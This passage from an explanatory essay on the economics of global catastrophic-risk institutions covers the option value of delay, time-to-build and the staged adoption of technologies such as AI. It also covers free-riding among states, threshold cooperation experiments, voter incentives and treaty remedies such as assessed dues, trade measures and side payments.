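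In Pindyck's example, a $2 billion policy would end the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it remains in the environment. In ten years, that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy has a net benefit of $500 million, which favors acting now. Waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage rises to $30 is better by $87 million. But if the pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, so that the harm is harder to reverse, acting now is better than waiting by $162 million.

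Greater uncertainty about the damage can make waiting more attractive. Changing the two possibilities from $10 and $30 to $0 and $40 keeps the average the same but raises the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million. The government would adopt the policy in the high-damage case anyway, but it would regret having acted early more if the damage turned out to be $0 than if it turned out to be $10.

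### Adding a set-up cost to the example

The same reasoning applies to the institution in the running example if it has an unrecoverable set-up cost. The yearly risk is 0.001% under one of the previous section's models and 1% under the other, which has a credence of 5%. Suppose that researchers will find out in five years which model is right, and ignore discounting.

1. The institution has a net benefit of $98 billion a year if the high-risk model is right, and a net cost of $1.9 billion if the low-risk model is right. With these credences, the average is a gain of $3.1 billion a year, or about $15.5 billion over five years.
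2. There is a 95% chance that the low-risk model is right. The government would then close the institution and would have wasted the set-up cost.
3. There is a 5% chance that the high-risk model is right. The government would then have paid the set-up cost in either case, so building early wastes nothing.

Building at once is better if 95% of the set-up cost is less than $15.5 billion, or if the full set-up cost is below about $16 billion. The $15.5 billion already includes the chance that the catastrophe happens during the five years, so an analyst shouldn't add anything extra for irreversibility.

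The limit depends heavily on the credence given to the high-risk model. It rises to $45 billion at a credence of 10% and falls to $0.5 billion at 2%. At 1%, the institution isn't worth running yet, even if it costs nothing to set up, but the government should still be ready to build it if the evidence changes.

The limit also doubles, to about $33 billion, if the answer takes ten years. Five years is optimistic for many of these dangers, because five years without a catastrophe would lower the credence in the high-risk model only from 5% to 4.8%. Waiting makes sense if someone is doing research that could settle the question, but a government that waits without such research will probably face the same decision again with almost the same evidence. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in its exercises on climate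 policy. Waiting can be best if we learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but not if learning is slow and a tipping point could come soon.

### When an institution takes years to build

We have assumed so far that the institution starts working on the day the government funds it. Real institutions first have to negotiate powers, hire experts and build equipment, and these delays favour an early start.

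Suppose the institution takes five years to become useful. If the government starts now, the institution will be ready when the researchers report. If the government waits and the high-risk model proves right, the world will go without protection for another five years, at a cost of $98 billion a year. At a 5% chance, the expected cost of waiting is $24.5 billion. Building now is therefore better if set-up costs are no more than about $26 billion, up from the earlier limit of $16 billion.

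The limit is even higher if construction takes ten years and the government spreads the set-up cost evenly over that time. If the risk turned out to be low, the government could stop halfway and waste only half the money. Starting now would then be better than waiting if the set-up cost were no more than about $52 billion.

*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) found a similar effect for a company resembling an electric utility. When a new plant takes one year to build, greater uncertainty about demand delays investment. When it takes eight years, uncertainty matters much less and can even lead the company to invest slightly earlier, in a smaller plant. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) also found that uncertainty can speed up investment when construction takes long enough, though only up to a point.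 The comparison with institutions is imperfect because demand for electricity usually grows, so the plant will probably be useful eventually, whereas a global risk institution may turn out to be unnecessary.

### Whether future knowledge justifies more caution today

Some decisions are about how much of a risky thing to use, not whether to build something. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider a substance that people enjoy now but that may prove toxic as it accumulates. They ask whether a society that expects scientists to learn more about the harm before it occurs should use less of the substance today than one that faces the same risk but doesn't expect this.

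Better information will let people use the substance freely if it is fairly safe and cut back if it isn't. This makes them better off on average, so they have less reason to hold back now. But their future use will also depend more on what they learn, and people who save more when their future is uncertain, a tendency economists call prudence, will want to hold back now.

Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of learning justifies more caution only if prudence is more than twice as large as absolute risk aversion. In the standard case where relative risk aversion is a constant *η* and consumption is *c*, absolute risk aversion is *η*/*c* and prudence is (*η* + 1)/*c*. The condition is then

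*η* + 1 > 2*η*, or *η* < 1

If *η* is exactly 1, the prospect of learning doesn't change how much of the substance people should use today. If *η* is above 1, they should use more today than if they expected to learn nothing.

This changes if people can't remove the substance once it has accumulated. Bad news might then make them wish they had used less, which is a separate reason for caution. In a numerical example, scientists will revise a 50% chance of the more serious harm to either 70% or 30%. When *η* is 0.5, expecting this news cuts today's best level of use from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if people can't remove what has accumulated. When *η* is 2, the two effects conflict, and more information can either raise or lower the best level of use.

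Weitzman's *η* of 2 and the withdrawn US guidance's 1.4 are both above 1, so with either value the case for extra caution has to rest on irreversibility. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that these other effects leave only a weak economic basis for the general advice to keep more options open when uncertainty is greater.

### Delaying a technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) applies similar reasoning to a technology, such as AI, that can spread through the whole economy. The technology speeds up economic growth, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some industries that have adopted it may then be unable to give it up. For example, schools might be unable to drop chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning.

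In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology leads to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. In each industry using the technology, the damage would be one to five times the industry's output, and half of those industries could not switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. By their formula, the probability of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

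The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do least harm. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes output in the far future a larger part of the total, so a short delay matters less. This holds only if the damage is larger than the technology's benefits. When the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

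Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too quickly. A government could tax its use, with higher taxes in industries where the harm to others is greater. It could also allow the technology in low-risk industries and ban it elsewhere until people have learned more, a policy that Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

The main weakness is their assumption that people learn about the technology at the same rate however widely they use it. Gans (2024) challenges this because some harms, such as job losses, are hard to assess until companies use AI, so slowing adoption also slows learning. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, this argument is weaker if people can't undo the adoption once they discover the harm.

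Whether it is better to build now or wait can depend on the harm. A government can learn about job losses by watching a few industries and then respond. Learning by experience is much less useful for a catastrophe, because the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a model in which people learn both by developing a technology and by waiting. It proposes limits on the speed of development that allow some learning by experience and let regulators stop development later if the technology proves too dangerous.

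### Designing an institution that can change

A government can choose an option between building a complete institution and doing nothing. The next table shows the total expected net benefit over thirty years in the running example, assuming the institution starts working immediately.

| Plan | Set-up cost of $10 billion | Set-up cost of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Build now and run it for thirty years regardless | $83 billion | $43 billion |
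| Build now and close it after five years if the risk is low | $128 billion | $88 billion |
| Wait five years and build only if the risk is high | $122 billion | $120 billion |

The option to close the institution is worth $45 billion. Without it, waiting would be better even if the set-up cost were zero, because the government would probably spend 25 years paying for an institution it didn't need. This is a strong argument for a sunset clause (an expiry date that governments can extend), as long as governments will let an unnecessary institution close.

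Being able to recover some of the set-up cost also favours an early start. In Pindyck's example, waiting is slightly better, but acting now is better by $98 million if the government can recover 90% of the cost when it reverses the policy. In the running example, recovering half would raise the limit on the set-up cost from about $16 billion to $33 billion. A new institution could therefore rent laboratories and borrow staff from existing agencies until its future is clearer.

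Building only part of an institution at first can also make sense. Suppose the set-up cost is $50 billion, but the first $5 billion would buy 40% of the protection at 40% of the running cost. This part is worth building now because its $5 billion cost is below its limit of about $6.5 billion. It is better to hold off on spending the remaining $45 billion, unless the delay in building the rest would be long.

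A pilot or other preparation can shorten that delay. Suppose the full institution takes five years to build and the government decides to wait. If spending $5 billion now on trained staff, tested equipment and a draft treaty cut the building time to two years, it would avoid three years without protection if the risk proved high. That is worth $14.7 billion in expectation. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, makes the related point that a pilot is valuable only if it changes what the company can do at the later decision.

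It also repeats a warning that delay preserves a real option only if there is a meaningful decision to make later. In the table, waiting is better at a set-up cost of $50 billion only if the government is at least 73% likely to build the institution after learning that the risk is high. If ministers expect their successors to lose interest, building now may be better even though a calculation that assumes follow-through favors waiting.

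Governments can also pay for better information. With a set-up cost of $10 billion, research certain to settle the question in five years would be worth up to $45 billion if the government would otherwise build the institution and never find out. A 10% chance of an answer would be worth $4.5 billion, more than two years of the institution's running costs. According to the 2003 US guidance, better information can be especially valuable before irreversible or large upfront investments. Farber cites an estimate that early information about climate thresholds could be worth as much as 3% of world output. But research is worth nothing for this decision if every plausible estimate of the yearly risk is above the break-even value.

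Research can also come too early or too late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when AI developers should pause to do safety research. Waiting for stronger models may make the research more productive, and its findings will have less time to go out of date. But earlier models then go without the protection of that research, and a later pause may itself be more dangerous. In the paper's model, research should come first if it is equally productive at every stage and its findings remain useful. Waiting is better only if stronger models make research more productive and earlier findings would have lost their value.

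## How the cost is shared among states

A government may also put off paying in the hope that another will pay. A lower chance of nuclear war or a pandemic is a global public good, which means that every country benefits whether or not it paid. The running example has mostly compared the institution's $2 billion cost with its $10 billion benefit to the whole world, but each government spends its own taxpayers' money, and those taxpayers receive only part of the benefit.

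### A good investment that no state will make

Suppose that 25 states would each bear 4% of the loss from the catastrophe. The institution is then worth $0.4 billion a year to each state but costs $2 billion a year, so none will build it alone, although together they would gain five times what it costs. If all 25 share the bill equally, each pays $0.08 billion a year. But any state could stop paying and still be protected, which economists call free-riding.

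| What happens | Yearly net gain to one state |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds the institution | $0 |
| The state builds it alone | −$1.6 billion |
| All 25 states share the cost | $0.32 billion |
| The other 24 pay and this state doesn't | $0.40 billion |

A state still gains by leaving even if the institution shrinks as a result. Losing 4% of its budget might make the institution 4% less effective, which would cost the world $400 million a year. The state that left bears only $16 million of that cost, and it has saved $80 million.

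Each dollar spent on the institution produces $5 of benefit worldwide, so a state gains from spending a dollar of its own only if it bears more than a fifth of the loss. A state that bears 25% gains $2.5 billion a year and would pay the whole $2 billion if nobody else did. The United States is in this position with the vaccine factories and would find them worth building even if it acted alone.

Two states of that size could still fail to fund the institution. Each nets $0.5 billion if it pays the full cost and $2.5 billion if the other does, so each would rather wait for the other to pay. If they decide separately, in one equilibrium each pays with a probability of 20%. Waiting is then worth 20% of $2.5 billion, or $0.5 billion, the same as paying, and there is a 64% chance that neither pays. Both would do better if they agreed to split the cost.

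States can also find it hard to agree on how to split the cost. In the estimates for pandemic influenza, lower-middle-income countries suffer more than half of the expected deaths and rich countries about 4%, but rich countries would pay most of the cost if contributions were based on national income.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by whose effort determines the result, and gives an example of each kind in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*. Limiting climate change depends on countries' total effort, because the atmosphere responds to the sum of their emissions. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest effort, since the disease could have spread again from any country that failed to stop it. The last natural case was in Somalia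 in 1977. The country's government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today.

Free-riding is worst when the result depends on total effort, as it does in the 25-state example. Barrett is confident that someone would pay to deflect an asteroid if astronomers knew it would hit Earth in 25 years, because even one country acting alone would gain far more than the mission would cost.

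There is less reason for that confidence before anyone has found such an asteroid. If a strike would cost a country $100 trillion, a mission to stop a certain impact is worth up to $100 trillion to that country. If the chance of a strike is one in a million each year, a permanent defence is worth at most $100 million a year to it. Deflection may therefore be easy to fund in an emergency and hard to fund in advance. This fits with DART's leader's complaint that space agencies can't afford to keep a defence on standby.

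Disease surveillance is closer to the weakest-effort kind, though a gap does less damage than in an eradication campaign. If outbreaks are equally likely to start in any of 50 countries and one of them has no working laboratory, the network can still catch 98% of outbreaks early. The gap is more serious if new diseases are most likely to appear in that country.

The risks of accidents at different laboratories add up, but the worst laboratories can account for most of the total. Suppose 99 laboratories each have a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of releasing a dangerous germ, and one careless laboratory has a 1-in-100 chance. The careless one accounts for about half of the total risk, so making it safe would reduce the total about as much as eliminating the risk at all the others.

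Deliberate misuse is closer to a pure case of weakest effort, because an attacker can look for the country with the laxest rules. Johnson (2024), in *For the Good of the Globe*, cites checks on mail-order DNA, which fail if a single country doesn't carry them out properly. New antibiotics depend on the best effort, so it may make sense to pool money in the country most likely to develop them. An inspection system for laboratories therefore needs nearly every state to cooperate, including some that would gain very little, while a drug or a spacecraft needs only one capable state willing to pay.

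### Experiments with a threshold

Joint effort prevents some catastrophes only if it reaches a threshold. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that this can solve the free-riding problem if the threshold is known and the loss is large enough. A state that cut its contribution would then bring the catastrophe on itself, so the danger deters free-riding as a penalty would.

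In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten.

1. Each player received €11 to spend on up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Players also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would leave out of pocket.
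2. Players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Neither was binding.
3. They then chose how many chips to contribute. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever had bought it.
4. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15.

With a known threshold of 150 chips, a fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute their shares saves that €6 but loses €0.75 in chip payments and €15 in the catastrophe, so contributing is better as long as the others can be trusted to do the same.

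In another version, a spinning wheel set the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, each player gains €0.20 from a chip that costs its buyer €1. The ten players together gain €2 per chip, so the group should buy 200 chips, but no player has a selfish reason to buy any.

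Barrett and Dannenberg also tested a version in which the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, and another in which both the loss and the threshold were uncertain. Ten groups played each version.

| | Both known | Only the loss uncertain | Only the threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average target proposed | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average total pledged | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
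| Average total contributed | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Groups that avoided catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, only two groups failed, each because one player contributed much less than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed and pledged more but contributed about half as much. Only four of those 20 groups contributed enough to have any chance of success. That chance was at most 20%, and all four failed.

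Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but this was a mild test. With a known threshold, contributing a fair share is worthwhile if the loss is more than €5.25, and the lowest possible loss was €10, so the players had no reason to doubt that the catastrophe was worth preventing. Governments that disagree about a loss by a factor of a thousand may well have that doubt.

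Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*. This is worth €15/*R* to the player who buys it, at a net cost of €0.95. Contributing can therefore be in a player's own interest only if

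*R* ≤ 15 / 0.95 = 15.8

In this second experiment, 500 students played with five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of success, while every group in the 140–160 version failed. Cooperation broke down very close to the limit given by the formula. Better science might therefore not improve cooperation until it has removed most of the uncertainty.

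The breakdown is less severe when people play repeatedly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people in groups of six contributed over ten rounds and could see what the others had given. When the threshold was known to be $120, nine groups in ten reached it. When it could be anywhere between $0 and $240, only three in ten reached $120, but the average group contributed $101, compared with $119 when the threshold was known.

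Some of the groups learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132. These groups contributed $124 on average, and seven in ten reached $120. Learning a wider range, $84 to $156, had little effect. Even with the narrower range, only two groups in ten gave the $132 that would have guaranteed that they met the threshold.

### From students to states

Different students played each version of these games, but they came from the same university and had the same money and rules for communication, so the uncertain threshold almost certainly caused the collapse in contributions. The games also show that promises are weak evidence of what people will do. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a later version that let players name and shame one another. They pledged more, but their contributions barely rose.

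The games can't show how often states would fail. The students were equally rich, had a few euros at stake and knew the exact range of possible thresholds. States differ enormously in wealth and exposure, deal with one another for decades, and may not agree on any range. They can also write treaties with penalties, which the players couldn't. Many global risk institutions also have no threshold. For example, each additional nuclear inspector makes a secret weapons programme a little easier to find.

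Selfish calculation also underpredicted how much the students would give. It implied no contributions when the threshold was uncertain in the 2012 game, but the average player bought about eight chips. Johnson argues that states, too, have moral reasons to pay, including fairness and reciprocity, and that these might persuade governments where economic arguments fail. The experiments give this argument some support, although the extra chips were too few to save any group.

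### What voters reward

A government may have little political incentive to pay its share, even if its country would gain from doing so. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in more than 3,000 US counties. Increasing relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending produced no measurable gain, even when a project began and finished within one presidential term.

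Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in total. The $7 figure is imprecise, since their standard error is consistent with a range of about $1.60 to $13, and an additional dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average one. Still, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

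Voters rewarded disaster relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, had no effect on the vote. This is discouraging for global risk institutions, which offer only shared benefits and often spend money abroad.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are to blame. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and only 20% wanted the reverse. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as others. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. If so, publicity could help, but a politician who expects no credit has little reason to spend money on prevention, whether voters are indifferent or uninformed. Neither paper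 tested whether voters would reward a contribution to an international body.

### Four remedies

For a treaty to work, states have to join it and comply with it, and it has to require enough of them to make a difference. Barrett thinks the Kyoto Protocol on climate change failed on all three counts. The United States stayed out, Canada joined but exceeded its limit by over 30%, and global emissions would have kept rising even if everyone had complied.

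**Assessed contributions** are fees that an institution sets for each member by a formula, usually based on national income. Members don't have to renegotiate their shares every year, but they can still fail to pay. The International Atomic Energy Agency funds its regular budget this way, and its members left nearly a third of their 2025 dues unpaid. A member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' dues, but it still benefits if the agency's inspections make war less likely. Members can also leave. When a country that pays 22% of the dues leaves, as the United States did at the World Health Organization, each remaining member has to pay 28% more to keep the budget the same.

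**Minimum-participation clauses** keep a treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. If the institution in the example required all 25 states, any state that refused would lose $0.4 billion of protection to save $0.08 billion, so each would have good reason to join. But the threat to abandon the institution may not be believable, because if one state refused, the other 24 would still gain by going ahead without it. As few as six states could share the $2 billion cost and come out ahead, so a state that expects the others to act in their own interest can refuse to join.

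The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and thirty years after it opened for signature in 1996, it is still not in force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The requirement protects states from being bound while their rivals are free to test, but it also lets any one of the 44 block the treaty. If fewer ratifications had been required, the ban would have entered into force, but without some of the countries that matter most.

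**Trade measures** punish states that stay outside. In the example, a penalty of more than $80 million a year would remove a state's reason to leave. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that once the loss from such restrictions exceeds the gain from free-riding, every country wants to join if it expects the others to.

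Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. This is the best record of the four remedies, but the trade measures don't fully explain it. Industry also found affordable substitutes, and the treaty's members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. The treaty did not end all cheating, and in 2019 scientists traced new emissions of a banned gas to eastern China.

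The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would be difficult to copy for many other dangers. They covered the same chemicals that caused the harm, whereas a country with unsafe laboratories may export nothing related to those laboratories. A broad trade ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it, and it could leave the laboratories with less money for safety.

A technical standard can sometimes achieve the same result without punishment. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the MARPOL treaty, which reduced oil pollution by setting standards for tankers that became more worthwhile as more countries adopted them. Checks on DNA orders might spread similarly if buyers in the largest markets bought only from companies that do them.

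**Side payments** go from states that gain a lot to states that would otherwise not take part. They suit dangers where everyone's protection depends on the state that does the least. Suppose a poor country bears 0.1% of the loss and would have to spend $50 million a year on its laboratories to make a $10 billion worldwide benefit possible. Its own gain is only $10 million, so it will refuse. The rest of the world gains $9.99 billion and could easily cover the $40 million shortfall.

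The Pandemic Fund's grants to poorer countries work roughly like this, but they have been far smaller than the G20's panel wanted, and nobody has measured how much they have reduced the risk of a pandemic. Side payments can also give a country a reason to neglect its laboratories until someone offers money. They also lead to free-riding again, this time among donors, because each rich country benefits from safer laboratories abroad no matter which of them pays.
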